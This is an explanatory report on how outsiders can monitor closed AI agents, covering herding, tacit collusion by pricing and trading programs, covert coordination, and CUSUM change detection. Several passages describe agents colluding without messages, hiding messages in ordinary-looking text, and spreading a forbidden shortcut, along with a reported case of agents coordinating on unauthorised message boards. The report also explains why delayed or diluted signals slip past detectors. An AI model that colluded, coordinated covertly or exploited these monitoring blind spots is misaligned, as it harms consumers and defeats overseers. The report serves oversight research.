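# Monitoring opaque AI agents from outside when their internals stay secret

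## What can an outsider see of AI agents, and what is there to catch?

Outside monitoring of AI agents means watching only the actions and messages that appear in systems the observer can see. A website's owner can do this with the log of incoming requests, and a stock exchange with its record of orders. Agents from different companies now buy, book, write and search on the same sites, while each company keeps the workings of its own agents secret. If such agents together begin to do damage, people who cannot look inside any of them may be best placed to notice. Whether they can notice early enough to stop it is an open question. The longest record of relevant experience comes from an older field, the supervision of trading programs on financial exchanges.

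### AI agents and where they meet

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop around the model. The model writes the next step, ordinary software turns that text into an action such as opening a web page or running a command, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The loop repeats until the task is finished. A chatbot that only answers a question has no such loop, so it is not an agent.

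*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, used a stricter test. To be included, a product had to reliably use at least three tools in a row on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Products that passed include Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Perplexity's browser Comet, which clicks through websites for its user.

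Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. But agents still interact when two employees' assistants edit the same document or calendar, or when a customer's agent contacts a help desk that a company built for people. Much of this contact is unplanned, and often nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

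### Why the insides stay closed

An AI agent is a black box when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not its weights, prompts, memory or reasoning. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, prompts are its written instructions, memory is what it stores between steps or tasks, and reasoning is the text it produces before acting.

Some people can see much more of the same agent than others can. Ten of the 30 products in the index show detailed traces of actions and reasoning to their own users, but not to the websites the agents visit.

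Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason agents' internals stay hidden. Staufer and colleagues found 23 of the 30 products fully closed. The other seven publish the software around the model, but nearly all the products depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose owners keep the weights private. Companies also keep internals secret for security, since anyone who knows an agent's exact instructions and safeguards can more easily write a web page that hijacks it. Privacy is another reason, because an agent's prompt and memory may hold a customer's letters, account details or medical history.

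Divided ownership can keep an agent opaque even when a company is willing to disclose everything it has. One company may train the model, a second write the software around it, a third set the agent up for its own use, and others supply the tools. HubSpot, a business-software company, offers an agent builder called Breeze. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. A regulator with full cooperation from either party would still see only part of the agent. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) treats the black-box setting as the most realistic one for monitoring, and lists private tools and privileged information among the reasons.

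### Three degrees of outside access

The operator of a single service has the narrowest view. An online shop's log, for example, holds the requests that reached the shop, each with its time, network address and user-agent string (a short line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself). The operator can't see what the same visitor did at a rival shop a second earlier.

Even telling agents from people is hard for a website. Only seven of the 30 products in the index publish stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six send Chrome-like strings from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's. For 21, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work. One product, ChatGPT Agent, attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can verify against a published key. Amazon threatened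 legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant and need not obey rules written for automated crawlers. An online shop that cannot tell which visitors are agents is unlikely to spot a pattern among them.

The operator of a shared venue sees every participant's actions there. The clearest example is a futures exchange, whose computers handle and automatically record every order. Traders usually cannot see who placed an order, but the exchange can trace it to the member that sent it. A marketplace where companies' purchasing agents bargain with suppliers' agents could keep a similar record. The operator can see how the agents interact, and most kinds of group behaviour are visible only in those interactions. But it cannot see what agents do elsewhere, so when they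 act on two venues, each operator has only part of the evidence.

A tester can also question the agents. Bridgeford and Helm did this with 99 agents, each of which answered as a particular member of the US Congress and drew on that member's Twitter posts. They asked each agent 100 questions on each of three topics, and asked every question 25 times at each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. That makes nearly 3.5 million answers per topic, and collecting them all took about 126 hours on one high-end AI chip. They repeated the questions because a language model's answer varies from one try to the next. A single different answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent has changed, though a shift in the average of 25 may.

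Questioning can reveal a change in an agent before the agent acts on it. But it requires agents to answer strangers, which an agent shopping for its owner has no reason to do, and it assumes that agents' answers under test resemble how they behave in use. It also examines agents one at a time, so a tester could know each of the 99 well and still not know how they would affect one another in a market.

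### The kinds of group behaviour at issue

Group behaviour here means a pattern that arises from agents reacting to one another and that nobody could find by studying any one of them alone. Five kinds matter most.

- In herding, agents copy one another's choices, so that an early lead grows regardless of merit.
- A feedback loop forms when the result of the agents' actions becomes the input to their next actions, and it can magnify a small disturbance into a large one.
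- Collusion is cooperation between supposed competitors at the expense of somebody else, such as sellers who all hold prices high; it can be tacit, with no message passing between them.
- Covert coordination means that agents cooperate through a channel that their operators did not intend or do not know of, for instance by hiding a message in the wording of harmless text.
- Overload of a shared resource happens when many agents each make a reasonable demand on something, such as a booking system, and together exhaust it.

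Several of these group behaviours look alike from outside, and they also look like things that aren't group behaviour. If 50 agents sell the same share within a minute, they may have copied one another or have a secret channel. They may also have read the same news, or responded to it in the same way because they run on the same model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Common causes are plentiful because most products are built on three families of models. The right remedy depends on the cause, since closing a secret channel does nothing about 50 copies of the same model. The cause may matter less for an immediate pause in trading, because the price falls either way.

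### Two rules and a book about flies

In April 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Two sellers had new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out how the sellers were setting their prices (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's program reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, because the product of the two multipliers is about 1.268.

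Each rule made sense for its owner. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and charged more to cover buying one elsewhere if an order came in. Either program would have settled on one sensible price if its competitor's price had been fixed, but together they drove the price up to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then a person stepped in (profnath, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011)), and the next day profnath's price was $106.23.

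The damage was slight, since used copies still cost as little as $35.54. But an inspector who checked either program alone for broken rules would have passed it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee good behaviour by the system, so one has to assess the effects on the whole system.

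The episode is also encouraging for outside monitoring. Eisen, an ordinary visitor with no access to either seller's software, recovered both rules to at least four decimal places from the displayed prices. But his case was easy because each program's rule depended on one number that never changed. An agent built on a language model may act differently because of a few words in its instructions or on a page it has just read.

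### False alarms, missed events and time

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise an alarm when nothing dangerous is happening (a false alarm), or fail to raise one when an agent behaves dangerously (a missed event).

"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm or the number of false alarms per day or year. A small share can still mean many false alarms. Bridgeford and Helm aimed for a share of 5 per cent. Checking 99 agents for a change between each of 14 dates and the next takes 1,287 tests, so a 5 per cent share would have produced about 64 false alarms if no agent had changed.

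The other two terms are detection delay, the time from the start of the dangerous behaviour to the alarm, and time to harm, the time from that same start to serious damage. An alarm is useful only if the detection delay plus the time needed to respond is shorter than the time to harm.

The book shows the trade-off between catching a problem early and avoiding false alarms. If Amazon had compared every price with a baseline, meaning a record of normal behaviour, and the spiral had started from an ordinary price, an alarm set at ten times the usual price would have gone off after ten daily rounds. An alarm set at twice the usual price would have needed only three, but it would also have gone off for plenty of out-of-print books that had simply become scarce. The slower alarm would have been early enough here, because the climb from about $135, the price bordeebook returned to afterwards, to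 the peak takes some 51 rounds, or seven weeks. Fast programs leave no such margin. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US stocks lost roughly $1 trillion in about 15 minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues.

### Why financial markets are the best precedent

Trading firms guard their trading programs as closely as AI companies guard their agents, and the programs react to one another faster than any person can follow. Exchanges and regulators have still supervised these programs for decades, mainly by monitoring the orders they send, and have left a long public record of what worked and what did not. Hammond and colleagues name financial markets among the fields that people working on groups of AI agents should learn from.

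A few market terms come up often. Their definitions mostly follow the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading in the United States.

- A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date at a price fixed now.
- An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and quantities, against which an exchange matches new orders.
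- Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much.
- A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, often from servers housed beside the exchange's own.
- A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that automatically pauses or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast; the term goes back to a presidential task force's report of January 1988, on the market break of the previous October.
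- Market surveillance is the analysis of order and trade records by exchanges and regulators to find manipulation and malfunction.

Something similar to the case of the book about flies can happen in financial markets. Many investors prudently leave a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. But when one such order executes, the sale may push the price down to the level of the next, which pushes it further. The CFTC notes that this cascade can cause a very large price move if no safety mechanism interrupts it. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists some of these mechanisms among the tools it would like to fund for AI, including circuit breakers and limits on how often agents may act.

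The precedent fits some settings much better than others. An order is a short, standard record of whether to buy or sell, how much and at what price, whereas an agent's message can be any text. An exchange also knows its members, binds them to common rules and can halt everything at once. Reid and colleagues distinguish such venues, where several organisations accept shared rules, from open environments such as the public internet, which have no central authority. They describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company sees everything its own agents do but nothing of the wider pattern they may be part of. An exchange can close that gap for its own trading because it holds everyone's orders in one place. On the open web, the corresponding records are scattered among thousands of site owners, many of whom cannot tell which of their visitors are agents.

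## How do groups of AI agents go wrong together?

Most evidence about how groups of AI agents go wrong comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers can run the same group many times and compare it with its members acting alone. Someone monitoring a real shop or market sees only one run and rarely knows what the agents would have done without one another, so a harm that is obvious in an experiment can be hard to recognise in the logs.

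### Herding on songs

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people listened to 48 unknown songs online and downloaded the ones they liked. When people could see earlier download counts, some arbitrary early leaders became hits. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with language-model agents, which act one at a time:

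1. The agent receives a persona (age, gender, country and favourite genres) and the 48 song titles, each with its number of recommendations so far.
2. It picks four titles.
3. It reads the lyrics of those four songs, sees their counts again, and answers yes or no to recommending each one.
4. Every yes adds one to that song's count before the next agent starts.

The agents never exchange messages, but a small early lead still helps a song, both because more agents choose to read it and because they see its high count just as they decide. A song that nobody picks cannot gain at all.

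For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 "worlds", with all counts starting at zero. One world of 1,440 agents showed no counts, so its results measure how much each song appeals to agents that choose independently. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed counts beside titles in random order. Another eight showed the counts and ranked the titles by them.

The main measure is the distance between the results with and without counts, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in a world with counts and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. The distance is zero when the shares match and grows as recommendations concentrate on songs that independent agents seldom chose. On average, the agents' distance was about nine times the human figure with titles in random order, and four times with ranked titles. It was two to three times as large for models that do not reason before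 answering as for those that do.

Different songs also became hits in different parallel worlds. In ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 agents (4 per cent of the total) predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did, for all 13 models.

The human figures come from the original Music Lab data and count downloads instead of recommendations. The comparison is loose because people heard real songs and sampled as many as they liked, while agents read the lyrics of computer-generated songs and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues call the human results a qualitative benchmark and say that only a matched experiment with people could settle how the two groups differ.

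Human herds mostly corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's later downloads followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than their earlier ones. With ranked songs, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.575 in the first half to 0.660 in the second. For agents, the average change in ranked lists was close to zero, and its direction varied by model. The likely reason is that a herd corrects itself only if its members' own taste is strong compared with the influence of the download counts. A person who hears a good obscure song may download it anyway, gradually raising its count. Most of the models gave the counts more weight, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every reasoning log. The worlds stopped at 720 agents, though, so a later correction remains possible.

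A monitor who saw only the public counts would see a few songs gradually pull ahead, which would also happen if those songs were better. The researchers could tell the difference because they had an independent world and eight parallel ones, which a real shop lacks. A shop's operator could build a baseline by hiding the counts from a random share of visitors, but an outsider could not.

### When a group prefers what its members do not

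An agent's preference when tested alone can be a poor predictor of what a group of such agents will choose. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few rounds, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree. The researchers picked word pairs that tend to expose bias, such as "straight" and "gay".

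In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' starting preferences in three ways:

- It amplified a preference that single agents already had.
- It created one where single agents had none. GPT-4o agents on their own were neutral between "White" and "African", yet their groups settled on "African" more often than not.
- It overturned one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

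In a small group, a few chance matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word, so either word can win. These accidents average out in a large group, leaving a slight tendency in how the model responds to a mixed memory. As the GPT-4o groups grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

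The speed of the change also depends on group size. Small groups agreed suddenly, within a few rounds. Medium-sized groups sometimes did the same and sometimes stayed divided for a long time before one word took over, so a long quiet period in the record would not guarantee stability. Very large groups took a predictable amount of time.

An observer could see the growing agreement in a log of the words used, but could not tell from it whether the agents already had the preference before they interacted. These results come entirely from simulation. For large groups, the researchers drew choices from a table of probabilities they had extracted from the models beforehand, rather than running the models themselves.

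### Using up what everyone shares

Agents can overload a shared service without copying each other or agreeing on anything. They face what economists call a social dilemma, in which each agent serves its user best by sending as many requests as it can, but all the users would be better off if every agent sent fewer.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three such games. To make groups of hundreds practical, they asked each model to describe a strategy and then turn it into a short program, which played the game. Half the requests called for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group, producing 9,216 programs in total.

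The researchers then simulated 512 users who compared results and tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the researchers scored the players' total earnings from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65 | 4 |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a stock that regrows | 91 | 15 |

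Larger groups do worse partly because of how the common fund works. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all players, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players, who then earn so much that others copy them. This copying is an assumption about users, so the figures indicate the direction in which group size pushes behavior and are not a forecast.

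The damage may come quickly even when attitudes drift gradually. In the harvesting game, the stock recovers fully each round if everyone harvests moderately. If half the players take a double share, the game's equations show the stock falling to 63 per cent of its original level after one round, 42 per cent after two and 29 per cent after three. If everyone takes a double share, the stock is gone in one round. The common fund also has a tipping point. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models, total earnings collapsed once the share of programs with cooperative instructions was down to about 40 per cent.

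Overload of a shared service is the easiest group failure to see from outside, because operators already measure total demand and remaining capacity. These totals do not show who is responsible, or whether the demand comes from thousands of ordinary users or one attacker. Willis and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which crawlers downloading training data for language models knocked small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that resembled a deliberate attack.

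### Joint profits without a message

Sellers or traders who collude usually have to talk to each other. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs could also learn to collude this way.

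In one simulated market, two trading programs are given an asset's true value. When the asset is underpriced, both can profit by buying it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and reduces the profit for both. They would earn more together if each bought less, yet each can earn more for itself by buying more while the other holds back. The programs use Q-learning, in which each keeps a table of how profitable every action has been in every situation and updates it after each trade.

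When others do little random trading, the price reveals when a program cheats. A large price move leads the programs to trade aggressively for about two periods, which cuts everyone's profits, and each program learns from experience not to trigger this. To test the mechanism, the researchers disturbed the price after training. The programs ignored a small disturbance but responded to larger ones by trading aggressively. With the previous price among their inputs, the programs had got about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, and earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing. When the researchers removed that input, the extra profit disappeared.

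In a market with a lot of random trading, the programs did not react to the disturbance but still made joint profits. When a bold trade does badly by chance, it gets a very low score in the table. The program then avoids that trade, so it never corrects the score. Both programs end up too cautious, which benefits both. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

An outside monitor would see little evidence of collusion in either market. Bursts of heavy trading after a price jump are common, and in the noisy market there is no burst. Collusion makes trading less liquid and prices less informative, but so do many other things. The change is also very gradual, since training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Nothing changes after training, so a detector with a baseline from that period would classify collusion as normal. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading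 in Financial Markets*, notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent, both of which may be absent here.

A newer version of the work, Dou's (2026) *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies programs that plan several steps ahead in a market where some investors buy simply because the price is rising. The paper reports that the programs learned, again without communicating, to push the price up together and then sell to those investors. This leaves a plainer trace because the price climbs well above the asset's value and then falls back. A supervisor would see the swing but would need to know the asset's true value to tell it from a legitimate rise.

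All these trading results come from simulations. Goldstein says that no data exist on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot look for the effect in real markets. He argues that the results should carry over well, because a program cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. That addresses a common worry about experiments on people, who may act differently when they know they are in one. But real markets may still differ from the simulated one, where the programs had identical learning settings and the rules stayed the same for millions of periods.

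### Language models as sellers

Language-model sellers can also keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices against one another. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period, then varied the competitors.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
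| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most kinds of variety among the agents weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Evidence from real markets is scarce and concerns older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others, which found that such software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

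The way a company connects a model to its prices also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs eventually charged close to cost, some only after millions of rounds. Language-model agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and issued a pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards cost. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

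When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes posted a very high price and the other settled just below it. The first would occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raise it again. On a public web page this would look like vigorous competition, even though both sellers' prices can stay well above cost. A monitor that looks for suspiciously steady prices would not flag it.

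When pricing agents collude, outsiders can see their prices but not the competitive level those prices exceed, which depends on the sellers' costs. The agents' reasoning would be better evidence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, who implanted worries about a price war in an agent's reasoning and saw its prices go up. From outside, the visible sign was that agents raised or lowered their prices after a rival did the same, which honest shops also do.

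### Misbehaviour that spreads

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of misbehaviour among agents to an epidemic. It starts from the news that OpenAI agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. In the paper's model, one agent accidentally finds a forbidden shortcut. Others come across its plan in a message or shared file, and some adopt it and pass it on. An agent stops spreading the plan when it corrects itself or somebody shuts it down.

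An accident may be very unlikely for any one agent and still be likely across the group. If each decision has a chance p of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 100,000 and the agents make 100,000 decisions between them, that chance is about 63 per cent.

Whether the misbehaviour spreads depends on R₀ = d × q, where d is the average number of other agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before it stops, and q is the chance that an agent it reaches adopts the plan. If R₀ is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R₀) cases, but if R₀ is above 1, it can spread to much of the population.

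Slower detection raises R₀ by increasing d, the time a misbehaving agent keeps running. Suppose that such an agent reaches one other agent an hour and runs for four hours, and that 40 per cent of the agents it reaches adopt its plan. R₀ is then 1.6, and the tenth round of transmission produces an average of about 110 new cases. If a monitor has each misbehaving agent stopped after two hours, R₀ falls to 0.8 and an outbreak ends after about five cases on average.

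Wu and colleagues tested parts of this account separately. They gave four model set-ups 20 tasks each. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the agents took a harmful action in 0 to 5 per cent of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of earlier work already heading towards the harmful action and told the agents to continue, they took it in 40 to 95 per cent of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when the researchers asked for the harm directly. They also found that two supposedly separate test environments in mini-SWE-agent, a public coding-agent tool, could pass data to each other over a shared network.

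They did not observe an outbreak. A different model had written the inserted records, and nobody has measured d for agents in use, so R₀ in any real system is unknown.

An outbreak of this kind would start slowly and then speed up. The first few cases would look like unrelated mistakes. Even a steep rise in incidents would not prove contagion, because a faulty model update could make many agents fail at once. To prove contagion, investigators would need a record of what each agent had read before it misbehaved. The operator of a shared message service might have that record, but a website operator who sees only incoming requests would not.

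### Do simulated groups conform too much?

Agents doing real work for different companies might copy one another far less than the agents in much of this research. The groups studied often consist of copies of one model, the prompt shows each agent the others' choices, and the song experiment doesn't reward good decisions.

Hashemi and colleagues anticipated part of this by giving each agent its own persona to vary the tastes in a group. Letting agents consider 12 songs instead of four weakened the herding but did not remove it. Most of the models showed little preference for the top of a list when the list had no counts, so a habit of picking whatever came first does not fully explain the herding.

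Other results support the objection. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 in ranked lists, and none of the 13 models tested is among the strongest available today. GPT-5 departed from independent judgement only about as much as people did. The researchers expect stronger models to copy less on simple tasks, though they think harder tasks and social pressure could bring the problem back. However, less copying did not reliably lead to self-correction.

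Keppo and colleagues' results also suggest that tests on groups of identical agents overstate collusion. How much this matters depends on how varied real agents are, and most rely on the same few model families.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In earlier work, Hashemi and Macy analysed about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network populated by language models, and found that the agents influenced one another. Their finding does not settle whether laboratory groups conform more than agents that work for different companies.

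## Why does an earlier alarm cost more false alarms?

An outside monitor gets its evidence one piece at a time, as prices, orders or requests arrive. Soon after a group of agents starts to do damage, the monitor has only a few observations from the dangerous period, and a few odd observations also turn up by chance when nothing is wrong. An alarm based on so little evidence will often be false. Waiting for more evidence makes false alarms rarer but gives the damage time to grow. Statisticians call this quickest change detection, and their theory shows how much delay a monitor must accept for a given rate of false alarms.

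### Adding up small pieces of evidence

The earliest methods come from factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this rule ignores earlier measurements and can be very slow to catch a small change. A machine that cuts every part slightly too long may go for weeks without producing one that falls outside the limits.

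In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up evidence of a change over time. It measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if the change has happened, divided by how probable it is if the change has not. Suppose a reading normally varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous behaviour would raise the average to 1. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x is then x − 0.5. A reading of 1.5 scores 1, so it is about 2.7 times as likely after the change as before. A reading of 0.2 scores −0.3, which is slight evidence that nothing has changed.

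CUSUM keeps a running total S of these scores, starting from zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of observation t)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. The total never drops below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a credit that later signs of danger would first have to cancel. Seven readings might produce these totals:

| Reading | 0.2 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
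|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 moves the alarm from the seventh reading to the sixth. No single reading is remarkable, since even a harmless stream exceeds 1.9 in about three of every 100 readings.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show how a lower threshold can cause false alarms. They simulated a stream whose average rises by 0.1 at observation 500, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change much sooner, but it also produced a false alarm at observation 112.

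Page designed CUSUM as a practical tool and did not prove that it was the best. Lorden (1971) showed in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure at every false-alarm rate.

### How long the alarm takes

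The delay depends mainly on G, the average number of observations between false alarms, and D, the average score of an observation after the change. D measures how much information each observation carries, and statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, readings average 1 after the change, so D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Before the change the average score is −0.5, which keeps S near zero.

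Over any run of harmless observations the likelihood ratio averages 1 and is never negative, so it can reach G in at most one run in G. A threshold of ln(G) on the logarithmic scale therefore keeps false alarms at least G observations apart on average. Once the change has happened, S climbs by about D per observation, so

delay ≈ ln(G) / D

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same number of observations to the delay. A fainter signal lengthens the delay far more. D depends on the square of the shift in the average, so if the average shifts by 0.1 instead of 1, D falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

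The formula is an approximation for large G and can be badly wrong for faint signals. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the delays for this example with G up to 10,000. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives equations for continuous monitoring that nearly match those results and also cover a G of one million.

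| Shift in the average | Observations between false alarms (G) | Delay from ln(G)/D | More exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 28 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,380 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 1,504 |

The figure of 1,380 cannot be right, because an alarm that went off at random once in 1,000 observations would have a shorter delay. The formula works only when G × D is large, and here it is 5.

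Even with the better figures, faint signals lengthen the delay far more than strict thresholds do. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds 14 observations to the delay for the clear shift. Making the signal ten times fainter multiplies the delay by about 24 at the looser setting and 62 at the stricter one. So finding a measurement that the dangerous behaviour changes strongly usually helps a monitor more than adjusting the threshold. At a shift of 0.01, with a false alarm every 1,000 observations, Moustakides and his co-authors report an average delay of 819 observations, which is hardly better than raising alarms at random.

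These delays are measured in observations, so their length in time depends on how often observations arrive. Twenty-four observations take more than three weeks if a monitor checks a book's price once a day, but only a fraction of a second on a busy exchange.

### Unknown changes and repeated evidence

This form of CUSUM requires the monitor to know what observations look like before and after the change. An exchange can learn what normal trading looks like from its records, but nobody can specify what a new kind of group behaviour will look like. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated groups of clients that each send a web service a few ordinary requests and together map out its contents. Its CUSUM detector caught 75 per cent of attacks that followed the two patterns used to build it, and 20.5 per cent of those that followed five other patterns.

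A monitor can run a separate CUSUM for each candidate change, but the number of detectors soon becomes unmanageable. A change that might appear in any combination of 20 data streams would require about a million. Normal behaviour may also drift as agents learn, so some detectors keep updating their baseline.

The theory also assumes that each observation is independent evidence, which is often untrue of agents' behaviour. Suppose 50 agents built on the same model read the same news and sell, and each sale adds 0.5 to S. The total rises by 25, well past the threshold of about 14 that should allow only one false alarm in a million observations. But the monitor has seen the same reaction 50 times, so the sales together should add only about 0.5. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in how each observation depends on the earlier ones.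 This is harder because the monitor needs a model of the normal dependence.

Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treated the start of a made-up passage in AI-written text as the change to detect. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on average, counting only the passages they caught, which were fewer than a third. They fell short mainly because the detector's score used less than a quarter of the information in the data. The minimum is a rough estimate, since Itkin calculated D from bell curves that fit the data poorly.

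### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

A detector that is nearly always right about each case can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a marketplace every minute, and that one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one a week. The detector goes off in 99 per cent of dangerous minutes and 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million minutes would look like this:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
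|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are true. The staff would get about 14 false alarms a day and one true alarm a week. The same arithmetic applies to indicators meant to warn of market crashes.

An alarm that is true 1 per cent of the time is still informative, because it has raised the probability of danger a hundredfold. If the danger continues and the detector's errors in different minutes are independent, about half of the alarms that sound two minutes in a row are true. The share rises to 99 per cent after three in a row, but waiting for the third delays the warning by two minutes.

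### A thousand detectors

False alarms increase with the number of detectors. If a marketplace runs 1,000 of the detectors just described, one for each agent, it can expect ten false alarms every minute. False alarms also increase when one detector makes many checks, as in Bridgeford and Helm's tests. Itkin's texts were about 120 tokens long, so a detector would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per token to limit false alarms to one harmless text in 100.

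To bring total false alarms back down to the level of a single detector, each of the 1,000 detectors needs a stricter threshold that makes its own false alarms a thousand times rarer. In the earlier example, this adds 14 observations to the delay in detecting the clear shift and about 1,260 to the delay for the faint one.

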